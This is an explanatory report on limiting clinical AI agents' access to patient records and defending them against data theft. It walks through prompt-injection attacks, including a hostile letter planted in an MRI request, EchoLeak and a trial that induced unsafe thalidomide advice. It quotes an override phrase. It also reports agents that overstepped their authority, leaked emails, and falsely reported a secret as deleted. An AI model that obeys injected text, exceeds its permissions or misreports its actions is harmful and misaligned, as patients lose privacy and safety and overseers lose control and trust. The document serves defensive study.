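The software needs a way to tell which patients' records an agent has reason to read. *Nationwide citizen access to their health data* describes a method Denmark already uses for human staff. Its national system looks for evidence of treatment, such as a hospital admission, a payment to a general practitioner or a referral to a specialist. If a doctor opens a record and the system finds no such evidence, the patient gets a letter. A hospital could run a similar check before an agent opens a record, using the message or appointment that started the task.

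Some work requires many records. To find patients who are overdue for a test, the hospital could run an ordinary database query, give the agent only the resulting list, and then start a separate session for each patient. Tallam gives no figures for how often such limits would interrupt useful work.

### What emergency overrides show about predicting need

Hospitals have long restricted access to records that staff may turn out to need. Many let staff override the restriction, often with a "break the glass" button, and log each override. How often staff do this gives some idea of how well the rules predict which records they will need.

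*Provider Responses to Patients Controlling Access to their Electronic Health Records* (Tierney, Alpert, Byrket and colleagues, 2015) describes a primary care clinic where 105 patients could restrict what staff saw. Patients could hide everything or only sensitive information, such as mental health or sexually transmitted infections. Over six months, 43 patients with hidden data returned to the clinic, and staff overrode the restrictions ("broke the glass") for six of them (14%).

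That low figure is weak evidence that staff could do without the hidden data. The software left free-text reports visible, so some of the information was still available. Staff also opened the record at only about half of the visits, and a clinician who doesn't suspect that something is missing has no reason to look for it. In a survey, 71% of the staff thought that restricting access would lower the quality of care, but Tierney and colleagues did not measure whether it did.

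In Norwegian hospitals, by contrast, systems mostly granted access by role, and staff constantly had to override the rules. Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined one hospital's logs and found overrides too frequent and widespread to count as exceptions. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* cites a Norwegian study in which about 45% of the system's users had used self-authorisation, and about half of 100,000 patient records had been opened that way.

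Hystad's master's thesis, *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal* (2014), surveyed staff and system managers about a newer system that tied access to decisions about a patient's care. Staff still needed many overrides to keep patients safe, because treatment was unpredictable and crossed departments. For the same reason, the doctoral thesis *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009) recommends that access follow the course of a patient's care.

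These hospitals were mainly deciding which staff could open which patients' charts. If that was hard to predict, choosing the relevant entries within a chart is likely to be harder. Limiting access by patient is easier for an agent than for staff, because an agent usually starts with a specific task for a specific patient. But this doesn't help much with choosing what to hide in that patient's history.

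A hospital can reduce the risk by keeping certain facts always visible. In Estonia, patients can close their records, but allergies, procedures from the past month and the last visit or hospital stay remain open to staff. An agent working under this rule would see the nine-year-old allergy but could still miss an earlier cancer.

If an agent can reach hidden data through an override, the hospital has to decide who grants the override. Letting the agent authorise itself would defeat the purpose, and letting it accept a user's word would be little better, because three of the models readily believed a false claim of approval. Permission should come from a logged-in clinician or from software outside the model. Overnight, an agent without permission could leave the case for the morning. Lee and colleagues recommend a logged override for refused calls because people may look for ways around a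 block that has no override.

Logs help only if someone reads them. Norwegian guidance in *Fact sheet 14 Access control* calls for a documented reason and a follow-up each time staff grant themselves access. Yet Rostad and Edsberg found that the log was too large to audit for misuse and that many of the recorded reasons were uninformative. *Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems*, a simulation study, concluded that checking even a few percent of the entries at a large hospital would be a lot of work. Agents could add far more entries, but their software could also automatically attach the task and the patient to each one, which would make unusual access easier to find.

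### Is reading itself an action?

Some critics of broad access would object to a hospital letting an agent read freely and controlling only what it does next, because reading is itself an action and can wrong a patient even if nothing leaves the hospital. *Elektronisk pasientjournal og taushetsplikt*, from Norway's health care regulator Helsetilsynet, describes confidentiality as an active duty to keep unauthorised people from gaining access, as well as a duty to stay silent.

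Hospitals already apply this view to their staff. *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access* reports that one US medical centre's monitoring system flagged 444 employees in seven months of 2018 for opening records without permission. The centre's warning email called such access a privacy violation, whether or not the employee told anyone what they had read. An agent's access may also disclose the record to the supplier that runs the model.

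People who discuss health care AI online seem to worry more about human oversight than about the collection of personal data. Nayan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Users' Security, Privacy, and Trust Concerns in Healthcare AI Systems*, analysed 6,514 Reddit posts, some of which raised concerns about AI having too much access to records. Of these posts, 31.6% were about human oversight and only 1.7% were about the collection of personally identifiable information. But Reddit users are not a representative sample of patients, and a rarely mentioned harm can still be serious.

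Supporters of broad access can accept limits on reading and still oppose hiding the patient's history. The hospital can set those limits by patient and by task. For the MRI request, the agent could read all of this woman's chart but nobody else's, and fetch her insurance number only when filling in the form. The same kind of gate could check reads, orders and messages.

This reply is less convincing for the sensitive parts of her own chart. She wrote in about her back and may not want software to read about her depression. Yet her antidepressant could interact with a painkiller, so hiding it could harm her. A hospital can leave part of this choice to the patient. Denmark, for example, lets people block health professionals from seeing particular diagnoses or prescriptions. If the agent has no more access than the clinician it works for, the same block will apply to it.

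## What goes wrong when an agent can read everything?

An agent with wide access to patient records can do harm if someone tricks it, if it makes a mistake, or just by holding the data. Blocking outbound actions helps most against theft, less against wrong orders, and almost not at all when a supplier's logs contain a copy of the chart.

### Three conditions for data theft

Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term prompt injection, set out when an agent is open to theft. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, argues that an attacker can easily steal data through an agent that combines three things:

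- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning text or images that an attacker could control
- a way to communicate outwards.

The attack works because a language model receives all its input as one sequence of text. That sequence includes the hospital's instructions, the nurse's request and the contents of an attached letter, and the model can't reliably distinguish whose instructions it should follow. An attacker may therefore succeed without breaking into the hospital's systems, by getting a few sentences into text the agent reads.

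An early case was EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that became public in June 2025. Armitage (2025) explains in *Prompt injection attacks* that an attacker only had to send an email. Copilot could read it and leak the user's information without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers. Armitage, a GP, warns that a similar attack on an agent in general practice could expose the practice's entire database. That would require an agent with access to every patient's record.

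Willison is sceptical of products that claim to detect such attacks. He says catching 95% of them is "very much a failing grade" in web security, because an attacker can reword the instruction in endless ways. He has collected dozens of reported cases, and says suppliers promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by closing the route the data would have taken. There are many such routes, including any tool that can load an image from a website or offer the user a link to click, since the web address can contain stolen text.

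A clinical agent usually needs private data and can rarely avoid untrusted content. Patients write messages and upload files, other clinics send letters, and an insurer's portal shows pages that the hospital doesn't control. Medical literature is another source. *From Guardrails to Compilers* (Zheng, Chua and colleagues, 2026) lists a poisoned trial abstract and a manipulated guideline excerpt among the threats to clinical agents.

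That makes outward communication the natural condition to remove, as AdventHealth did by choosing a product with no connection to the live internet. But an agent that only checks coded potassium results reads little outside text, and a medical search tool can work without patient data. The MRI agent is harder to protect because it needs all three conditions, so the hospital can limit the ways it communicates externally but can't block them all.

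### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta proposed a related test, the Agents Rule of Two, in October 2025. It also names three properties: processing untrustworthy inputs, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and changing state or communicating externally. An agent should have no more than two of them in one session. If a task needs all three, the agent should work only under the supervision of a person or some other reliable check.

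The main difference is in the third property, which for Willison covers sending data out and for Meta also covers changing a system. Suppose an agent reads uploaded letters and the chart, and can place orders in the EHR, but can't send anything outside it. The agent has only two of Willison's properties, so an attacker has no obvious way to steal the record. But it has all three of Meta's, because a hostile letter could lead it to place a harmful order.

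Meta's rule also covers tasks that need everything. The MRI agent could run under supervision, or the hospital could divide the work between sessions. One session might read the uploaded letter without access to the chart and pass on only a few fixed fields, such as the dates of physiotherapy. A second session would read the chart and complete the form. An attacker could still put false dates in the letter, but would find it much harder to get an instruction through to the second session.

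An agent with only two of these properties is not necessarily safe. For example, an agent that never reads untrusted text can still send a letter to the wrong patient.

### A hostile document in the MRI request

Suppose the patient's message about her back comes with a letter that appears to be from a physiotherapy clinic. An attacker may have given her the file or taken over her account on the hospital's patient portal. The letter contains a passage written for software. Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, note that such passages can be disguised in white space, metadata or images, so a nurse who opens the file may see nothing unusual. The attack could then proceed as follows:

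1. The agent opens the letter because the insurer wants evidence of earlier treatment.
2. The model receives the hostile passage along with the nurse's request and treats both as part of the job.
3. It searches for records that the MRI request doesn't need. It may find one patient's chart or those of every patient the nurse can look up, depending on its access.
4. It places what it found in a web request, an attachment or a message that the attacker can read.
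5. It completes the MRI request as usual, so the nurse has little reason to look further.

Data restriction limits the damage at the third step, and action restriction limits it at the fourth. A list of approved websites would stop the agent from contacting the attacker's site, but not from replying to the patient, which is a normal part of the task. If the attacker controls her portal account, the reply goes to the attacker.

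Limiting the agent to this patient's chart helps a great deal because the attacker could not obtain anyone else's notes, though they might still obtain notes from this chart that the portal doesn't show. A clinician who reads the reply before it goes out might also notice the extra material.

The hostile passage could also do harm without asking for any data. It could tell the agent to report that the patient has completed six weeks of physiotherapy, so that the insurer approves the scan. The agent would then send a form containing false information to the correct insurer through the approved portal. Network controls don't check whether a form is true, so the hospital would need to check it against the patient's chart.

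### How often do injected instructions work?

The main medical trial, *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025), tested whether attacks could make a model give bad advice, not whether they could steal data. It used 12 scenarios in which a patient consults a chatbot. In each one, the attack tried to make the model recommend an unsuitable treatment. These treatments ranged from red ginseng for diabetes to thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, for nausea in pregnancy.

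Each conversation had six turns. In the main experiment, software added a hidden instruction to the patient's request for treatment in the third turn, and the attack succeeded if the model made an unsafe recommendation in the fourth. Some instructions tailored the treatment to the patient's circumstances, while others backed it with invented studies or guidelines. The researchers ran every scenario three times on each of three small commercial models, with and without the attack.

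They then tested three flagship models on the thalidomide scenario in October 2025, five times each. This time they put the instruction at the start of the conversation, to simulate an attack in which malicious code in the patient's browser, such as a compromised extension, alters a message before it reaches the model.

| Model | Scenarios | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | All 12 | 36 of 36 |
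| Gemini-2.0-flash-lite | All 12 | 36 of 36 |
| Claude-3-haiku | All 12 | 30 of 36 |
| GPT-5 | Thalidomide | 5 of 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Thalidomide | 5 of 5 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Thalidomide | 4 of 5 |

The attack succeeded in 94.4% of conversations with the small models, which made unsafe recommendations in only 3.7% of conversations without it. In 69.4% of the attacked conversations, the bad advice persisted two turns later, after the patient had asked about safety. Claude-3-haiku refused to recommend thalidomide in all three attempts. The later success against Claude 4.5 Sonnet used a refined attack, so the two results don't show that the newer model was weaker.

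The 94.4% figure can't be applied directly to the physiotherapy letter. The attacker in this trial could change the user's own message, which a model is supposed to obey. An attacker who can only put text in a document is in a weaker position, at least if the developer has trained the model to treat documents as information. The chatbots also had no tools, and no clinician reviewed their advice. The results for flagship models come from 15 conversations, and those models were more than a year old when OpenAI released its health care agents. These results are good evidence that a more capable model can still be misled, but not of how often a current agent would be.

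The trial's main lesson for hospitals is that an attack can endanger a patient without moving any data. Blocking every route by which data could leave the hospital would not have changed any of these results.

### The agents that gave away their owners' email

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave agents much more freedom. The agents ran on isolated machines and had memory, email accounts, access to the chat service Discord and unrestricted control of the command line. Twenty AI researchers then spent two weeks trying to make the agents fail. Each agent had an owner, and no one else who contacted it had authority over it.

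In one case, a researcher who was not an agent's owner told it that he urgently needed some emails. He rejected the agent's suggestions, accused it of breaching privacy and got an apology. Then he asked for a table of every email since the previous day, saying a list would be quicker to filter. The agent returned 124 records with senders and subject lines, most of them unrelated to him. When he asked for the contents, it supplied the text of nine emails, also unrelated to him.

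In a second case, the researchers placed a Social Security number, a bank account number and medical details in an owner's ordinary correspondence. The agent refused a direct request for the Social Security number, but when asked for the full email, it handed over everything unredacted. An instruction to protect certain kinds of data may therefore work when someone asks for the data by name but fail when the data is part of a larger document, and much of a patient's chart consists of such documents.

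In both cases, the agent disclosed the data in a reply to the person who had asked for it, through a channel it was meant to use. Neither case needed hidden text or a strange website. In a clinic, that person might claim to be a patient's daughter or a doctor at another hospital. Blocking the open web would not prevent this. The hospital would have to use software or staff outside the model to verify who was asking and what that person was allowed to receive.

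Both leaks came from agents running Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, with no restrictions on tools. Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures can happen and did not estimate how often they do. Some attempts failed, including one to get an agent to help fake an email's sender.

### Harm without an attacker

An agent can send a correct letter to the wrong person because two patients share a name, or choose the wrong clinic from a list. Any harmful action an attacker could induce might also happen by accident, though probably less often and on a smaller scale. A list of approved recipients prevents some of these errors but not all, because the wrong patient is usually on the list too.

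Agents can also exceed their authority while trying to do what someone asked. One of Shapira and colleagues' agents had agreed to keep a secret it received by email when someone other than its owner asked it to delete the message. It had no tool for deleting mail, so after warning her and getting her approval, it reset its own email setup, which cut off its access to its owner's mail. She had no right to approve this. The agent reported that the secret was gone, but the email remained in the provider's mailbox.

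Newer models may be better at staying within their limits. After its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond what it has permission to do. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. This is a large improvement, but on a single test that OpenAI designed and ran on its own models. The test also didn't cover clinical work, where the limits are often less clear. For example, a nurse who asks an agent to "sort out" an MRI request may or may not want it to cancel a conflicting appointment.

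Wrong orders and bad clinical advice are easier to count. Stanford HAI's *Stanford Develops Real-World Benchmarks for Healthcare AI Agents* describes an early benchmark in which about a dozen models attempted 300 clinical tasks in a simulated record system. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, completed 70% of them. Later models are much stronger, and a failed task isn't necessarily dangerous.

OpenAI measures safety more directly. Its November figure for computer-use agents, from its own evaluation, is that 99% of 325 simulated inbox tasks were clinically safe, which means about three were not. At that rate, a health system handling 2,000 messages a day would give about 20 unsafe responses. The true rate is uncertain because there were so few failures. Three in 325 is statistically compatible with a rate between about 0.2% and 2.7%, or 4 to 54 messages a day.

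OpenAI's *ChatGPT connects health records and healthcare sources* reports a separate evaluation of answers that draw on a connected patient record. Physicians gave 4,363 ratings and judged 99.1% of responses safe, which leaves roughly 39 unfavourable ratings. According to Fierce Healthcare's *ChatGPT for Healthcare unveils new integrations with Epic, public health data sources*, the evaluation covered 27 clinical uses, including medication review and handoff summaries. The larger number of ratings makes this safety figure more precise, but the figure applies to written answers, and an agent that also clicks through a portal can fail in more ways.

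An unsafe response does not always lead to harm, because a clinician may correct the draft or the patient may question the advice. But the clinician will catch fewer errors if she stops reading drafts closely because 99 in 100 are fine.

### Harms that closing the exits does not prevent

Some harms begin as soon as the agent reads the record. If a supplier runs the model, it receives the chart text even when all of the agent's outbound actions are blocked. If the supplier keeps a copy, someone could steal it, or a court could order its release. How long the supplier keeps the data then matters more than which websites the agent is allowed to use.

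The hospital's own audit logs may create more copies of patient data, because a detailed log can contain much of the chart. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends removing personal information from logs where necessary, and limiting how long sensitive data stays in an agent's memory and who can read it. A log that records which documents the agent opened, without copying them, would often be enough.

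Limiting which patients' charts an agent may open can also fail if the agent has memory. Suppose an agent works on one patient per session but keeps its notes from earlier sessions. A note it saves on Monday about a woman's depression could be available when it writes to her brother on Tuesday. Her information could then reach his chart even though the agent never opened both charts in one session. Something similar happened to the agent with the secret. When its owner asked it the next day to post a summary of its previous day, it published a long account of the episode, including the secret's existence, on a social network for AI agents.

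An agent can disclose private information simply by answering a question. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* gives the example of a user who tells a poorly secured system to ignore its instructions and list every patient diagnosed with HIV. The list appears on the user's own screen, so the agent takes no outbound action. An agent can also disclose too much when the user has no bad intent. For example, a receptionist might ask when a patient is next due at the clinic, and the agent might mention that the appointment is for a termination of pregnancy.

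Combining harmless-looking facts creates a further risk. Zheng and colleagues point out that a series of tool calls, each permitted by itself, can join data that the hospital's policy keeps apart. A sexual health clinic's appointment list might show only patient numbers, and another table might match those numbers to names. An agent allowed to read both could work out who attends the clinic, and checking each call separately would not detect this.

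Data restriction is the more direct control for all these harms, since nobody can keep, log or repeat what the agent never received.

### A simple model of theft

A rough calculation shows how the two kinds of restriction work together against theft:

expected records lost = chance of a hijack × chance that a route out is open × records reachable

The second factor is the chance that a hijacked agent finds a usable route. Restricting data mainly reduces the number of records the agent can reach, while restricting actions reduces the chance that a route is open. Neither greatly reduces the chance of a hijack, which depends on the model and on what people send it.

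The illustrative figures below assume a 10% chance per year that an agent is hijacked at a hospital with 100,000 patient records. Without action restriction, a hijacked agent finds a way to send data out half the time. Blocking most routes reduces this to 5%. Capping how many patients' charts the agent can open reduces the number of records it can reach to 1,000.

| Controls | Calculation | Expected records lost per year |
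|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 × 0.50 × 100,000 | 5,000 |
| Data restriction | 0.10 × 0.50 × 1,000 | 50 |
| Action restriction | 0.10 × 0.05 × 100,000 | 500 |
| Both | 0.10 × 0.05 × 1,000 | 5 |

The cap reduces the expected loss a hundredfold and the blocked routes reduce it tenfold, so together they reduce it a thousandfold, but only if they fail independently. Suppose one gateway enforces both, and there is a 2% chance that a wrong setting disables it. The expected loss is then 0.98 × 5 + 0.02 × 5,000, or about 105 records, which is about 20 times the 5 records in the table. A hospital can reduce this risk by enforcing the cap in the record system and the blocked routes in the network, under different administrators.

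The average also doesn't show how bad a single year could be. With action restriction alone, the hospital has a 0.5% chance of losing all 100,000 records, compared with a 5% chance of losing 1,000 with the cap alone. A hospital that could not survive the larger loss might prefer the cap even if the averages were equal.

The second factor, the chance of a way out, is hard to estimate because attackers look for whichever route is open. If the agent can reply to patients and the attacker has a patient's account, that chance may be close to 100% however many websites the hospital has blocked, but the cap on records would still hold.

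### Why wrong orders need a separate calculation

The theft model leaves out an agent that orders the wrong drug. No record leaves the hospital, so the expected loss is zero. The harm depends on other factors:

wrong orders that take effect = orders drafted × share that are wrong × share of wrong orders that the checks miss

Action restriction lowers the last factor. Data restriction can raise the share that are wrong, because the agent can no longer read the allergy or the kidney result. It can also raise the share that the checks miss, because software can't apply some rules without the patient's own record. In examples from Zheng and colleagues, software should stop an order for a drug that interacts seriously with the patient's warfarin, a blood thinner. It should also stop a standard dose of a drug cleared by the kidneys when kidney function is below a set level, and a plan that depends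 on transfusion when the patient has declined one.

There is some evidence that this access matters. Zheng and colleagues cite a 2024 intensive care trial in which alerts tailored to the patient's record reduced the use of high-risk drug combinations. Clinicians overrode about 90% of untailored alerts.

Suppose, again with illustrative figures, that an agent drafts 10,000 orders a year. It gets 1% of them wrong when it can read the full chart and 1.5% when it can read only part of it. A clinician's review misses a fifth of the wrong orders, and adding a software check that reads the whole record cuts that to a tenth.

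| What the agent sees | Checks | Wrong orders that take effect |
|---|---|---|
| Full chart | Clinician | 20 |
| Narrow view | Clinician | 30 |
| Full chart | Clinician and software | 10 |
| Narrow view | Clinician and software | 15 |

With these figures, hiding history from the agent increases wrong orders by 50%, whichever checks the hospital uses. If the software also had only the narrow view, it would catch fewer of them, and the last figure would rise from 15 towards 30. Hiding history could instead reduce wrong orders if irrelevant notes confuse the agent, so a hospital would have to measure both error rates on its own tasks.

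Hiding parts of a patient's history makes each stolen chart less revealing but can make orders worse, so the two calculations conflict there. Limiting access to other patients' charts creates no such conflict, because the cap accounted for the whole fall in reachable records in the theft example and would leave the error rate unchanged for most orders.

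## Can patient data be stopped from leaving?

A hospital can block most destinations an agent has no reason to contact, using software that the model doesn't control. It is much harder to ensure that an approved recipient, such as an insurer, gets only the data it should.

The weakest control is an instruction in the prompt, such as "never send patient data outside the hospital". The model may not follow it, and an attacker can try to persuade the model to ignore it. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 105 simulated scenarios in which someone tries to get private information from an agent. In one, a woman wants her ex-husband's mental health diagnosis. The agent's prompt included instructions to verify who was asking and obtain consent before sharing anything.

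The agent leaked 1.9% to 3.0% of the private items under the attacks used to develop this prompt, but 43.8% to 75.6% under three new attacks. The new attacks contained no hidden instructions. They worked because the model didn't detect that it was disclosing private data, so it never began the checks.

The researchers then added software outside the model that checked every outgoing message, whether or not the model had noticed a problem. Leaks fell to between 0% and 3.3% across their tests. The agent still completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% under the best prompt-based defence. Shim and colleagues did not test prompt injection, but *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) also suggests that defences work better outside the model. It cites defences inside the model's context that stopped nearly every attack until attackers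 adapted, after which over 90% of attacks succeeded. In its own small, preliminary test of a defence outside the model, the attack success rate stayed below 5%.

### How a network allowlist works

An allowlist is a list of permitted destinations or actions, with everything else refused. Maiti (2026), in *Caging the Agents*, describes a network allowlist for AI agents at a health technology company. A similar one for the MRI agent would work as follows:

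1. An administrator lists the destinations the agent needs. These might be the EHR, the server that runs the model and one insurer's portal.
2. The hospital runs the agent in an isolated environment whose only route to the network goes through a filter.
3. The agent tries to open a connection, and the filter compares the destination with the list.
4. If the destination is on the list, the connection goes ahead. Otherwise, the filter blocks it and logs the attempt.

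The filter works the same way whether the agent has been hijacked or is merely confused, because it doesn't depend on why the agent is connecting. The list needs upkeep, because large web services often change their numerical addresses and staff sometimes need temporary exceptions. The filter also checks only where a connection goes, so it would let the agent send the patient's whole chart to the insurer.

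### How a credential proxy works

An agent needs a password or a digital key to use most services. If the agent holds the key, an attacker who hijacks the agent can copy it and use it from another computer, where the hospital's allowlist doesn't apply. A credential proxy lets the agent use the service without holding the key:

1. A separate program next to the agent stores the keys. The agent's own environment contains none.
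2. The agent sends the proxy a request without a key, for example to ask whether the insurer has approved a scan.
3. The proxy checks the request against its own limits on destination, size and frequency.
4. The proxy adds the key, forwards the request and returns the answer to the agent.

An attacker who controls the agent can still send requests through the proxy, but can't take the key and use it elsewhere. The size limit might also stop the agent from uploading an entire chart. The method suits tool calls better than computer use. On an insurer's login page, software outside the model would have to type the password and keep it out of the agent's screenshots.

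### Nine agents at a health technology company

Maiti's allowlists are part of a design for nine agents at a company whose subsidiaries serve large hospital networks. The agents whose allowlists he gives do development, operations and security work. The design has four layers:

- a sandbox that separates the agent from the machine it runs on
- a credential proxy
- a network allowlist for each agent
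- rules and labels in the prompt that tell the model which text to distrust.

Maiti calls the prompt layer the most brittle of the four because it is the only one that depends on the model following instructions.

In March 2026, an AI agent that audits the other agents found four high-severity problems, all involving credentials. Two machines had keys written into start-up files, including 12 keys on one machine. Two had configuration files that any program on the machine could read, and one of these files held all of an agent's stored credentials. The company fixed all four problems the same day. These findings are a good argument for a credential proxy, since an attacker could have used the keys without a sophisticated attack.

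The paper offers much less evidence that the full design stops leaks. Its table of security measures lists the sandbox, the proxy and the per-agent allowlists as the target of a migration. The newest machines in use, from 9 March, had only one of the four layers, the prompt rules. They still kept keys in files and filtered only website-name lookups.

Maiti says the design covers nine of the eleven attack patterns from *Agents of Chaos*, but claims all eleven in the paper's abstract. The claim is based on matching attacks to defences, not on testing the design against attacks. The design directly addresses eight of the patterns, according to the paper's table. Of the other three, one is outside the design's scope, one is helpful behaviour that needs no defence, and one is only partly defended against.

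The mapping also overstates protection in places. It lists the network allowlist as helping to prevent the disclosure of 124 emails, but the agent sent them through a channel it was meant to use, which an allowlist would have permitted.

The paper describes a 90-day deployment, though its dated steps span about five weeks, from 3 February to 11 March. Maiti is vice president of trust at the health technology company Commure and runs another company, nFactor Technologies, so he has a professional interest in the design's success.

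### When approved destinations leak

The allowlist for Maiti's operations agents includes the messaging services Slack and Telegram. An agent with access to either could post patient details there, and the network filter would detect only a connection to an approved service.

Researchers have repeatedly found this weakness in commercial products. Willison lists cases from 2025 and 2026 in which agents could send private data out through destinations that the supplier had approved. He recommends allowlists, but warns that destinations nobody can use to extract data are tricky to find. Agents have also got past network restrictions without an outside attacker, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 when they broke into Hugging Face.

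A hospital can reduce the risk by approving only destinations that accept limited kinds of input. For example, an insurer's portal that accepts one type of form is safer than a general messaging service. A proxy can also limit the agent to one account or one operation.

### What Lockdown Mode gives up

Some suppliers offer a ready-made version of these network controls. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced an optional setting that is also available in ChatGPT for Healthcare. It limits or turns off:

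- live web access
- images in responses
- Deep Research, which searches many sources and writes a report
- Agent Mode, in which ChatGPT carries out tasks on websites
- network access from Canvas, its editing workspace
- live connections to other services
- file downloads.

ChatGPT can still browse, but only saved copies of web pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. Ordinary software enforces these restrictions, whatever the model writes.

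Lockdown Mode is meant to stop data theft, but it doesn't stop prompt injection itself. Privacy Guides' *ChatGPT Adds Lockdown Mode for Protection Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that a saved web page could still contain hostile instructions. These might lead the model to give bad advice or put a false statement in a draft. Administrators can also allow particular apps and choose which actions are available in each one. Privacy Guides notes that an app that connects to a network is another possible way for data to leave.

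For the MRI request, a hospital could approve an EHR app, which would let ChatGPT read the chart and draft the order and the reply. Staff would have to complete the insurer's form themselves because ChatGPT couldn't access the live portal. OpenAI says most users don't need the setting, and its announcement gives no test results. Turning it on would make little difference to a hospital that uses ChatGPT mainly to review charts, but a hospital that bought it to automate prior authorisation would lose the main benefit.

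### Labels that follow the data

Network controls treat all data sent to an approved destination alike. With information-flow control, each piece of data carries labels, and software compares them with the destination before anything is sent.

In Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, one label lists who may read the data and another records whether it came from a trusted source. When the agent combines two pieces of data, only people who may read both may read the result:

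readers of (A and B together) = readers of A ∩ readers of B

Suppose a patient, her clinic and her insurer may all read the dates of her physiotherapy, but only she and the clinic may read a note about her depression. Only she and the clinic may then read a summary that draws on both, so the agent can't send it to the insurer. Similarly, anything that draws on an untrusted source counts as untrusted.

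Before a tool call goes ahead, the software can apply two rules:

- Everyone who would receive the data must be on its list of readers.
- If the action has real consequences, the decision to take it must rest only on trusted data.

The rule about readers would keep the depression note from the insurer. The rule about trusted data would stop a hostile letter from making the agent send a message, even to a recipient who could lawfully read it.

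These rules alone would often stop the agent from finishing its work. A model mixes together everything it reads, so once it has read the depression note, the software must treat anything the model writes as possibly drawing on that note, and would block the whole insurance form. Similarly, after the agent reads one outside letter, all its later decisions count as untrusted.

### How CaMeL and FIDES avoid the problem

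CaMeL and FIDES, two systems published in 2025, divide the work between two models, as *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) explains. A planning model chooses the tool calls but doesn't directly read untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the text but has no tools, so a hostile passage can distort that model's answer but can't make it send anything.

In CaMeL, the planning model turns the user's request into a short program before it receives any data from the tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks the rules before each tool call.

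FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the planning model decide one step at a time. When a tool returns data with stricter labels than anything the planning model has seen so far, the software stores the data and shows the model only a name for it, such as "letter 1". The planning model can then do one of three things:

- pass "letter 1" to another tool without seeing what it contains
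- have the quarantined model answer a question about it, and restrict the answer to a fixed form, such as yes or no
- open the letter, after which the stricter labels apply to everything it does.

A yes-or-no answer is too short to contain an instruction, so a hospital might let the planning model act on such an answer even when it comes from an untrusted letter, although the answer could still be false.

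### How secure and useful are they?

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 simulated tasks in four settings and 36 attacks. Against an unprotected agent running GPT-4o, 152 attempts succeeded. With FIDES and its rules switched on, the benchmark recorded three successes, but the researchers inspected them and judged that none was a real breach.

The protected agents also completed fewer of their ordinary tasks. The table gives the share each agent completed when nobody was attacking it.

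| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Label rules alone | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with label rules | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

FIDES completed an average of 50% of tasks across the four settings, compared with 84% without protection and 42% with the rules alone. Its lead over the rules alone grew from 8 to 16 percentage points when the researchers replaced GPT-4o with the stronger model o1.

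Many tasks failed because the rules worked as intended. For example, some banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is also how a prompt injection works. Hospital agents are also supposed to act on outside text, such as a referral letter that asks for a blood test.

The perfect security result is a best case, because the fields the researchers labelled as untrusted were the ones the benchmark's attacks used. A hospital wouldn't know the attacks in advance and would have to decide which parts of its records an attacker could reach.

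Later tests of CaMeL also found strong security and a large loss of usefulness. In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) ran it with 15 open-weight models, most of them small. Only 20 of 13,935 attacks succeeded, 17 of them against the same model. But CaMeL completed just 24.9% of ordinary tasks, compared with 59.4% for unprotected agents, and processed more than three times as much text. Small models often couldn't write a program that ran, and one failed in 68% of its attempts.

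A hospital would probably use a stronger model, which should write better programs, but that may not be enough. In *Environment Steering*, Summers, Raghunath and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL with the much larger Qwen3 235B on a benchmark of less predictable tasks, and again found few successful attacks but low task completion. Both groups compared CaMeL with their own systems.

CaMeL's security also rests on an argument from its design, not a formal proof, according to *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026). In June, *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses* said that testing CaMeL against attackers who adapt to it was still future work.

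Neither system fully prevents a recipient from inferring private information from the agent's choices. Suppose the agent marks the MRI request as urgent because it has read about an earlier cancer. No text from the cancer record reaches the insurer, but the insurer can guess that the chart contains something serious. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that FIDES doesn't stop such indirect leaks. Stopping them would mean barring the agent from almost any outside action after it had read private data. *The LLMbda Calculus* gives an example in which CaMeL misses a similar leak because private data determines which part of a program runs.

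Information-flow control also makes each task more expensive. *SPIDES* (2026), which applies it to agents that work in a web browser, estimates that each task costs $0.37 to $1.42 with it and $0.17 to $0.66 without it. The extra cost would probably be acceptable for an authorisation form that takes staff several minutes.

### Labels in the MRI request

The insurer needs some facts about the patient, so a rule that keeps everything in the hospital would make the task impossible. With information-flow control, the hospital could handle the form like this:

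1. Every entry in the chart starts with a label that allows only the clinic and the patient to read it.
2. For this request, the hospital adds the insurer as a reader of the facts the form asks for, such as her name, her insurance number, the reason for the scan, and when her symptoms began.
3. A nurse names the patient and the insurer when she starts the task, so neither choice depends on outside text.
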